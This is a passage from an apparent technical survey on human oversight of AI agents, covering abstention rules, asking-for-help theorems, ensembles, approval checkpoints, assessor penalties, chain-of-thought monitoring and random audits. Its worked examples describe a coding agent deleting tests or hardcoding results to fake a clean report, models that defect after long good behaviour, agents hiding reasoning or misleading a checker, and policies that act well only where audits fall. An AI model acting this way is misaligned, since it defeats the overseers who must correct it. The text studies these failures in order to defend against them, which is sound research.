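As an example, Plaut points to a theorem about situations in which trial and error is too dangerous. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, one that leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and one that leads to 0 forever. By the time the agent learns which is which, it may be too late, but a mentor could show it the right action. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations can do almost as well as the mentor, even if mistakes are irreparable. Its average shortfall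 and its rate of requests both fall toward zero over time.

The theorem supports asking for help as a way to learn, but it is weaker evidence that agents have an incentive to ask. Its agent asks because the algorithm contains a rule for asking in unfamiliar situations, and an agent left to decide for itself might not. The theorem also assumes that what the agent learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The agent asks less often over time, which is a success if it has learned the right lesson from its mentor but gives people fewer chances to notice if it has learned a wrong one.

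Plaut's reply is reasonable as a plan for training. Preventing a wrong goal is better than catching one, and an agent that is still learning has no settled objective to protect. But in making this reply, Plaut gives up the claim that requests for help can protect people from an agent whose training has failed. Designers also still have to find out whether training succeeded. An agent that asks for help because it is unsure what people want could behave exactly like one that asks because training rewarded asking, until asking stops being useful to the second agent.

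The off-switch game has the same gap. The proof assumes that the agent wants to give people what they want, even if it is unsure what that is. An overseer judging a finished agent is unsure whether this assumption holds, and the agent's uncertainty about U can't settle the question.

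## Can disagreement among possible policies reveal what one policy's confidence hides?

An overseer who can't rely on one agent's doubt can compare several candidate policies instead. Many policies usually fit everything an agent did in training, and some of them would act differently in a new situation. *Agreement-based abstention* lets the system act only where all of these policies choose the same action, and calls a person where they differ. It doesn't matter how sure each policy is. (Repeated samples can't provide this test, because they all come from one policy.)

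*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) develops this idea for classifiers that answer yes or no. The learner starts with a class of possible rules and a set of labelled examples, and discards every rule that gets an example wrong. The remaining rules form the *version space*, and the learner answers a new case only if they all give the same answer.

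Suppose the true rule is in the class and every label is correct. The true rule then gets every example right, so the learner never discards it. If all the remaining rules give the same answer, that answer is right because the true rule is among them. The error rate on accepted cases is therefore exactly zero, whereas the calibration methods described earlier only keep it below a limit with high probability. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no learner that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases than this one. They point out that thresholding a confidence score, as most systems do, is not the best way to decide when to abstain.

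The price is coverage. With N possible rules and m examples, the share of cases that the learner rejects is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

(N + ln(1/δ)) / m

Doubling the number of examples halves this limit, but the limit grows with N, whereas a learner that may make a few errors needs examples roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N, which is about 14 for a million rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that their limit can't be much lower in the worst case. If the class is infinite, the learner may have to reject every case. This happens for some distributions of cases even when the classifiers separate cases with a straight line, but for easier distributions, such as a mixture of bell curves, the rejected share shrinks toward zero as examples are added.

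The learner can detect disagreement without listing the rules. With straight-line classifiers, it adds the new case to the examples with the label "yes" and checks whether some line still separates the two classes, then does the same with "no". If both labels work, the rules disagree and the learner abstains. These cases are also the ones worth labeling, since a label that every remaining rule predicts can't eliminate any of them. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) shows how to turn a method for abstaining in this way into an efficient method for choosing which labels to request.

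A single wrong label could make the learner discard the true rule. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, therefore keep every rule whose training error is close to the lowest. If all of these rules agree on an answer, it is very probably the one that the best rule in the class would give. But the best rule can be wrong, so agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. As with the calibration guarantees, "best" also means best according to the labels, even if a deleted test is labeled a success.

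### Two policies and one coin

The CoinRun agent shows how this differs from a confidence threshold. Suppose an overseer considers two policies, "reach the wall" with a weight of 0.8 and "reach the coin" with a weight of 0.2. They choose the same actions throughout training, so the weights don't change.

Then a level appears in which the coin is behind the agent, to the left.

| Policy | Weight | Probability of going right | Probability of going left |
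|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the wall | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Reach the coin | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A system that follows the likelier policy goes right with probability 0.99, which would pass almost any threshold. Averaging the policies by weight helps somewhat, because the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794, but that would still pass a threshold of 75%. Under the agreement rule, the system asks for help because the two policies choose different actions.

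The answer is also very informative. If the expert goes left, Bayes' rule raises the weight of "reach the coin" to

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96

A single request for help at the right moment can resolve what no number of training levels could. Under El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule, the system would make that request even if "reach the coin" had a weight of one in a billion. But it would also ask for help whenever any other policy that fits the training data disagreed, including "reach the wall, except in levels with a purple background". A usable system therefore needs a way to ignore policies that are too unlikely.

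### An imitator that acts on what its models share

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a system that learns to act like a person, the demonstrator, and can ask that person to choose an action at any step. Neither the demonstrator nor the environment has to be predictable, and the environment never resets after a mistake. The imitator works as follows:

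1. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and gives each one a weight. The list can be infinite, such as all programs that run fast enough, with less weight for longer programs.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designer chooses α.
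4. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
5. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

In training levels, both CoinRun policies go right with probability 0.99 and left with probability 0.01. The lower of the two policies' probabilities for each direction add up to 1, so the imitator never asks. When the coin is behind the agent, the lower probability is 0.01 for each direction, so the imitator asks with probability 0.98, provided α is at most 0.2. At 0.3, the imitator would have dropped "reach the coin" and gone right with probability 0.99 without ever asking.

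Cohen and colleagues prove two results that limit the choice of α. Let w be the starting weight of the correct model of the demonstrator. Then

chance that the imitator always keeps the correct model ≥ 1 − α/w

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

With w = 0.2 and α = 0.002, the imitator keeps the correct model with at least 99% probability. The second result means that the imitator asks less and less often, because a sum over infinitely many steps can be finite only if its terms shrink toward zero. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but raises the limit on its requests. Since α has to be well below w, this limit grows with about the fourth power of 1/w, so halving the correct model's starting weight raises it about sixteenfold.

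As long as the correct model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be to take it. If the demonstrator would never delete a failing test, the imitator won't either. Cohen and colleagues extend this to whole sequences of events, assuming the environment responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. If an event would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator, it stays unlikely under the imitator. But this bound is weak, because it shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. An event that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion years could be far more likely under the imitator without violating the theorem.

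In a small test, the demonstrator worked for a travel agency and recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator chose among about half a million models, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About 12,000 steps in each run called for a recommendation, so the demonstrator made roughly 4% of them. The theorem's limit on the sum of cubed probabilities would have been above 10⁴⁴. The method can evidently do much better than its guarantee, at least when the correct model is among the candidates, as it was here.

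### A model that waits to defect

Some models may predict the demonstrator perfectly for a long time and then do something harmful. No amount of earlier data would distinguish such a model from the correct one. A system that follows only its most likely model could follow the harmful one and do the harm with full confidence.

If the imitator has kept the correct model, it asks the demonstrator for help when another model defects. The correct model gives the harmful action a probability near zero, so when a defecting model favors that action, the two share almost no probability on any action. This disagreement triggers the request, and the demonstrator's response eliminates or nearly eliminates the defecting model. The same thing happens if most of the models defect at once, however confident they are, because the correct model still disagrees with them. A defecting model can avoid triggering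 a request only by favoring the actions the correct model favors.

But there may be many such models. Suppose the imitator starts with 1,000 equally likely models, of which one is correct and 999 each defect at a different step. Each defection leads to one request and eliminates one model, so the demonstrator has to answer 999 times. Cohen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the weight of the correct model rises only slightly at each step. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which quickly raises the correct model's weight if most of the others make early errors. This doesn't help against models that defect only after the initial period.

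Another objection is that the starting weights could favor the wrong model. Suppose each additional bit of program length halves a model's weight. The correct model, a detailed description of a person, is long. A program that has its own aims but predicts what the person would do and copies it for now might conceivably be shorter. If it is 20 bits shorter, it starts with about a million times the weight of the correct model, so α has to be below one in a million to keep the correct model on the list. The limit on requests contains a factor of 1/α³, which would then be at least 10¹⁸.

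One reply is that this is a worst case and that each defecting model is still exposed only once. The real number of requests would depend on how many different moments the models defect at, which nobody knows how to estimate. Both sides can accept the theorem and still disagree about whether the correct model would have enough weight in a usable list to keep the number of requests practical. Cohen and colleagues concede that they have no general advice on estimating that weight, and that the list may not include a program that matches a real person exactly.

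### Why asking isn't enough without similarity

Someone has to be available to resolve the disagreement. In the earlier example, which Plaut calls the *Heaven or Hell problem*, one action leads to a high reward forever and the other to none. Without help or some further assumption, the agent can only guess which action is which.

A mentor solves the problem in this one situation, but an agent that meets a new situation at every step would have to ask at every step. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of requests falls toward zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In the paper's model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities.

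The proof uses many small risks. Suppose situations are points on a line that consists of 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The mentor's answer in one section is no guide to any other. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is

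e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25)

or about one in 77,000. No single action looked dangerous.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell escape this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn. They also need an assumption about similar situations, which they call *local generalization*. (The impossible case satisfies this too, so similarity alone isn't enough.) For any two situations s and s′,

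| payoff in s of the mentor's action for s − payoff in s of the mentor's action for s′ | ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Here the payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a fixed number. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.5 apart, applying the mentor's advice for one situation to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points. The assumption covers only the mentor's actions, so other actions can have very different results in similar situations.

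The agent keeps a weight for each policy in the class and uses the weights to pick one at random. It follows that policy's proposal only if the mentor has already recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to update the weights. The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity check limits how bad each error can be. If the similarity threshold is chosen to suit the length of the planned run, both the added chance of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

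This agent guards against a confident policy by requiring a precedent from the mentor rather than agreement among all the policies. The chosen policy's confidence, however high, can't substitute for that precedent.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions affect what they meet next. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and acts independently. An agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven therefore loses reward at every later step. Their agent never sees the reward and learns only from the mentor's answers, so a faulty reward signal can't mislead it. The total shortfall and the number of requests both grow no faster than about

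T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows requests in about 3% of steps with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. With ten dimensions, the rate would fall to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. The theorem shows that learning by asking is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone could afford it.

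### What counts as similar?

Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization with the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, local generalization may fail when spots are compared only by size, but a better description of the two spots would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or the value of L, only how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

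This assumption is still a strong one. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only a few pixels, so a distance based on pixels would put the new level close to training levels where the correct action was to go right. The assumption would then hold only with an enormous L, which would make the guarantee useless. A suitable distance has to be sensitive to the coin's position, so it already contains much of what the agent failed to learn. Plaut leaves open whether standard anomaly detectors measure anything like a suitable distance, and the CoinRun results suggest that some don't.

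Plaut notes that smoothness assumptions like these also make it hard to represent the difference between a near miss and a catastrophe, although a near miss is one of the few ways to learn about a catastrophe without causing it. A car that passes another with a few centimetres to spare is in nearly the same situation as one that crashes, but only the crash is irreparable.

### Can an agent learn safely when nobody answers?

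*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe fallback. At each step, the agent either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees the policy's reward for a step only if it follows the policy.

They assume that one situation is fully familiar and that the policy earns a positive reward there. They place this situation at the origin and measure unfamiliarity by the distance from it. Their assumption about similarity applies directly to the reward r for following the policy:

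|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The reward can therefore fall as the agent moves away from the familiar situation, but only gradually. At a distance of 3, it can fall by at most 3L.

The agent draws a ball around the origin with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of steps it expects to take, and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and follows the policy in each one until the results show with high confidence that the average reward there is negative. It then abstains in that cube permanently. For a million steps, the radius is about 14, so a single error inside the ball reduces the reward by at most about 14L. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible choices goes to zero if situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

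They also prove that some caution is necessary but can't always succeed. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no agent can do well, because trying the policy even once may be ruinous and never trying it may mean missing a reward at every step.

Inside the ball, this agent handles doubt in the opposite way to the agreement rule. It acts when the evidence is unclear and abstains only once the evidence counts against the policy. That is reasonable when errors near the origin are tolerable, since the agent has nobody to ask there. But it requires the agent to see the true reward after it acts. A coding agent whose reward is a clean test report would delete the tests, see a high reward and have no reason to stop. The agent also has to know L, and it can't improve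 the policy, only decide when to use it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable, because any single loss becomes small by comparison after enough further steps.

### Do real ensembles contain the right policy?

Nobody can list every policy that fits a large neural network's training data, so in practice designers train a handful of networks, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. But an ensemble contains only policies that training tends to produce, while the zero-error rule requires every policy that fits the data, including those that training is unlikely to produce.

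Suppose training produces the goal "reach the wall" 80% of the time and "reach the coin" 20% of the time. If five networks are independent, the chance that all of them head for the wall is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and with twenty networks it falls to about 1%. But networks trained on the same data with the same method are unlikely to be independent. If there is a 70% chance that some feature of the data leads every network to the wall, the chance of a shared error stays at 70% or more however many networks the designers add. When that happens, the ensemble will agree with complete confidence, but its agreement will not be evidence that the goal is right.

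*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) described this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors in the scores, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in later training. Neither kind eliminated the problem, because all the members of an ensemble shared some errors. Later evidence supports this. An ensemble did no better than chance at deciding when to ask for help in CoinRun, and when three leading coding models agreed on whether a task would succeed, they were right only 13% of the time.

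Ensembles that take less compute to train may be worse in this respect. Rabanser's method compares versions of one network saved during training and abstains where their answers differ. This works very well for ordinary classification errors and doesn't require training several networks. But the saved versions all come from one training run, which settles into one solution, while separate runs can reach different ones. If that run learns to "reach the wall", its late versions will probably disagree about how to cross a difficult gap but agree about where to go.

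Designers could make the members of an ensemble as different as possible while requiring each one to fit the training data. This runs into the problem of infinite classes, because a large network can often fit almost any set of labels. It could probably fit the training data plus a new case whether that case is labeled "yes" or "no". Under the strict agreement rule, such a system would ask about nearly everything. To be useful, it has to exclude some policies as implausible, and the training data can't show whether the right policy is among those excluded.

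A more modest approach is for the designers to write down a few candidate goals. For the coding agent, these could be "write working code" and "produce a clean test report". Most of its actions serve both, so it could work without interruption until it proposed to delete a test. It would then have to ask, even if it gave the second goal almost all the weight. The agent would make few requests and need no measure of similarity, but the designers would need a reliable way to tell which actions serve each goal, and they would have to think of the right distinction before the agent did any harm.

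## What can an overseer check besides the policy's own confidence?

An overseer can tell that some actions are harder to undo than others without listing the agent's possible goals. Deleting a customer's records deserves review whether the agent has misread the request, has the wrong goal or is right. A review rule can therefore depend on what an action does rather than on the agent's confidence.

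This is different from raising the confidence threshold for high-stakes actions. A policy that reports 99.99% confidence passes even a 99.9% threshold, whatever its goal.

### Reviewing actions by their stakes

Singapore's government tells organisations to require human approval at certain checkpoints in their agents' work. The triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. An agent can meet any of these conditions even when it is completely confident.

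Liu and colleagues' tests showed that agents are poor at applying such rules on their own. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore put the check in the software that runs the agent, after the agent chooses a tool and before the tool runs. The software pauses the agent when an input or permission is missing or a fact is unverified. Any commitment or high-impact change needs the user's explicit permission.

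The organisation decides in advance which tools count as high-impact, so the agent doesn't have to judge this. A separate model reads the conversation, but not the agent's private reasoning, and checks whether the user approved this particular step. The agent can't skip the check, although it might still mislead the second model with what it writes in the conversation.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested such checks with seven models on simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 scenarios something was missing, and in 24 matching scenarios the user had supplied it. The checks stopped between 87.5% and 91% of the hazardous actions and let through between 75% and 92% of the approved ones. Many of the hazardous cases they didn't stop may have been harmless, because agents sometimes declined without calling a tool, leaving nothing to stop. Written instructions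 to be careful worked less well. With them, GPT-4o blocked more hazardous actions but carried out only one of the 24 approved actions, compared with 19 without the instructions and 22 with the checks.

The main drawback is that someone has to write a policy for every tool. A small team can do this for a fixed set of payroll operations, but an agent with hundreds of connections needs decisions from people with authority over each connection. Reviewers also have limited attention, so if half of all actions count as high-stakes, they will soon approve almost everything, as Anthropic's testers did.

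For the coding agent, a rule that any change to a test needs approval would stop the deletion even if the agent were 99% confident. But the agent can also get a clean report by writing the expected results directly into the program. That edit is easy to undo and falls within the assigned task, so a rule based on stakes would not flag it, and someone would have to read the code to catch it.

### Asking outside assessors

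The reader could be another AI model, possibly a weaker one that people trust more. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to combine several such assessors, which they call *Calibrated Collective Oversight*. The agent offers a few possible actions and scores each by its own preferences. One option is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing or handing the task back. Each assessor then scores every option, and the differences from the default add up to a penalty:

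penalty = sum over assessors of | score for the action − score for the default |

The system picks the action with the highest value of

agent's own score − λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the assessors count. Suppose three assessors examine the coding agent's options.

| Option | Agent's score | Assessors' scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the task back (default) | 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
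| Fix the code | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Delete the tests | 1.0 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.6 |

The agent deletes the tests when λ is 0, fixes the code when λ is between about 0.14 and 3, and hands the task back when λ is 3 or more. The assessors only have to score a harmful action differently from the default. They don't have to know the agent's goal or agree on what it should do.

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the system adjusts it after every action:

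new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the harm rate the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, so λ has no net change when the harm rate is exactly 5%.

Overman and Bayati prove that over T actions,

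average loss ≤ α + ((λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1) / T

where λ_max is the level at which the default wins in every situation. If λ_max is 3 and λ starts at 0, the extra term is 11/T, or 3.7 percentage points over 300 actions and 0.1 over 10,000. The proof works because every harmful action pushes λ up, and once λ reaches λ_max the system takes only the default, which is harmless by assumption. Unlike guarantees from a calibration set, this one doesn't require later cases to resemble earlier ones. It holds even if an adversary picks the situations.

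In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch for each of 300 software issues. The minimal patch was the default. Each thorough patch had a 50% chance of being written under a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. The agent's score for a patch was the number of steps spent on it. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, assessed the patches, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

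The harm rate followed the target closely. Comparing these results with those of a cruder method shows how much the assessors contributed. The cruder method uses the thorough patch at random, just often enough to produce the same harm rate, and otherwise uses the minimal one. The last column of the table gives its expected result, calculated from the first and last rows.

| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved | Issues solved by random mixing |
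|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | |

The assessors improved on random mixing by about one percentage point at most, or three or four issues out of 300. So the method controlled how often the system took a risk, but there is little evidence that the assessors could tell which patches were risky. One possible reason is that the penalty counts any difference from the default, so it also penalises an honest, thorough patch that the assessors prefer to the minimal one.

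The method adapted quickly. When the share of thorough patches with a secret instruction jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, its harm rate during that stretch was 6.1%, against a target of 5%. A majority vote among the assessors, with a threshold that also adjusted over time, had a harm rate of 18.2%.

Results were better in a text adventure game, where the system had to avoid unethical choices. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps, and the agent earned about as much reward as it did without oversight. A stricter target of 5% cut violations to 6.2%, but reward fell by about a quarter.

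This method requires a default action that does no harm, which is hard to find if the agent is, say, halfway through moving a database. For every other action, at least one assessor must give a score different from the default's. Someone also has to find out whether each action was harmful. Overman and Bayati knew which patches had come with a secret instruction, but a real security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Until someone finds it, the system counts the patch as harmless and lowers λ. If people discover only half of the harmful actions, the true harm rate could settle near twice the target.

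Rare harm is a more basic problem. The policy in the earlier example deliberately takes five harmful actions in 10,000, a rate of 0.05%, so a 5% target permits all five. Long stretches of good behaviour also lower λ, so the system is least restrained when a policy that has delayed its harmful actions finally takes them. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions.

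Assessors can also share the agent's blind spots. Ten copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, for the same reason that an ensemble can agree on the wrong goal. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers now oversee the agents they use internally mainly with AI monitors, which they often build from their own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test whether the monitors would detect a rogue agent.

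Checking every action also takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model that examined every action detected 66 of 81 unsafe runs (81.5%) and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Examining only the actions flagged by a filter that takes less compute used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false alarms, but detected only 72.8% of the unsafe runs.

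### Can the assessor read the agent's reasoning?

Many monitors read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning can help clarify what the actions alone don't show, such as whether an agent deleted a test because it believed the test was obsolete.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are declining, some faster than expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps. They are also better at keeping something out of their written reasoning when told to, although this doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

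OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, while reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI considers its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Monitoring remains useful, particularly when the reasoning openly describes a bad plan, but an overseer should put less weight on reasoning that looks innocent.

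### Auditing at random

Outside assessors and rules about stakes both depend on someone recognising which kinds of action might be harmful. Random audits don't need that recognition to choose what to examine. Auditors pick some of the agent's actions at random and study them closely, so a policy can't escape an audit by reporting high confidence or making its actions look routine.

If each action has a probability r of an audit and k actions are harmful, the chance that the auditors examine at least one of the harmful ones is

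1 − (1 − r)^k

If an agent takes five harmful actions, a random audit of 1% of all its actions has a 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% chance of including at least one of them, and an audit of 10% has a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance. To reach 95%, auditors would have to examine about 45% of the agent's actions.

These figures assume that auditors always recognise the harm. If they recognise it only some of the time, r must be multiplied by the recognition rate. If auditors matched the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, auditing a tenth of the actions would have a 6.6% chance of catching at least one of the five, and auditing all of them would have a 52% chance. Auditors who have time to investigate should do better than testers in the middle of other work, but a well-hidden security flaw may be harder to spot than a plainly dangerous command.

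Frequent problems are much easier to find than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether researchers understand the AI-produced work they rely on. If researchers would fail a quarter of these audits, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

What can an overseer conclude if the audits find nothing? Suppose a share p of actions is harmful. The chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − p)^n, and for p = 1% and n = 300 that is

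0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If at least 1% of actions were harmful, all 300 audits would come back clean less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean audits, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below about 1%, which is the 3/n rule from the discussion of calibration sets. But among 10,000 actions, that bound still allows nearly 100 harmful ones. If only five of the 10,000 were harmful, all 300 audits would come back clean about 86% of the time.

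When an agent is tested only a few times, its true rate of damage could still be high even if every run is clean. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran an agent repeatedly on business tasks such as updating contracts and closing support cases. In one task the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem seven times out of eight. For tasks with eight runs and no damage, the 95% interval for the rate of damage extended to 37%. For tasks with sixteen runs and no damage, it extended to 21%.

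The calculation also assumes that the harmful share stays the same. Three hundred clean audits in June are weak evidence about July if the developer updates the model in between, or if a user lets the coding agent edit tests for the first time. A policy that can predict which actions auditors will examine can behave well on all 300 and differently elsewhere. This is a problem for the common proposal to require approval less often for agents with good records, because a record earned under some conditions may not hold under others.

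Auditors can reduce these problems by choosing actions only after the agent has taken them, and by continuing to audit indefinitely. They will still usually find harm late. If they audit 1% of actions, the first harmful action they examine will on average be the hundredth harmful action the agent has taken, however often such actions occur. At 10%, it will be the tenth. This delay may be acceptable for edits that people can reverse, but payments and backup deletions need review beforehand.

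### Where confidence still helps

Random audits are an inefficient way to find ordinary mistakes, and the agent's confidence can help an overseer choose which decisions to review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies an auditor who sees a confidence score for each decision, from the system itself or a separate verifier, and wants to keep errors low with as few reviews as possible. The auditor learns whether a decision was wrong only by auditing it, so an overseer who reviews only low-confidence decisions will never find out how often the confident ones are wrong. Some audits therefore have to go to confident decisions, if only to check the score.

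Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are ordinary errors and five are deliberately harmful. Half of the ordinary errors fall evenly among the 1,000 actions with the lowest confidence, while the agent reports high confidence in all five harmful actions. Reviewers can examine 1,000 actions and recognise every problem they see.

| Actions reviewed | Ordinary errors found | Chance of finding a harmful action |
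|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 least confident | 50 | 0% |
| 1,000 at random | 10 | 41% |
| The 500 least confident and 500 of the rest at random | About 29 | 24% |

Moving all the reviews from the least confident actions to random ones means finding 40 fewer ordinary errors in order to find, on average, half a harmful action. Counting only the damage from each action, this is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than 80 times as bad as an ordinary error. The case for random reviews is stronger than that, because finding even one deliberately harmful action would give the overseer a reason to stop the agent altogether.
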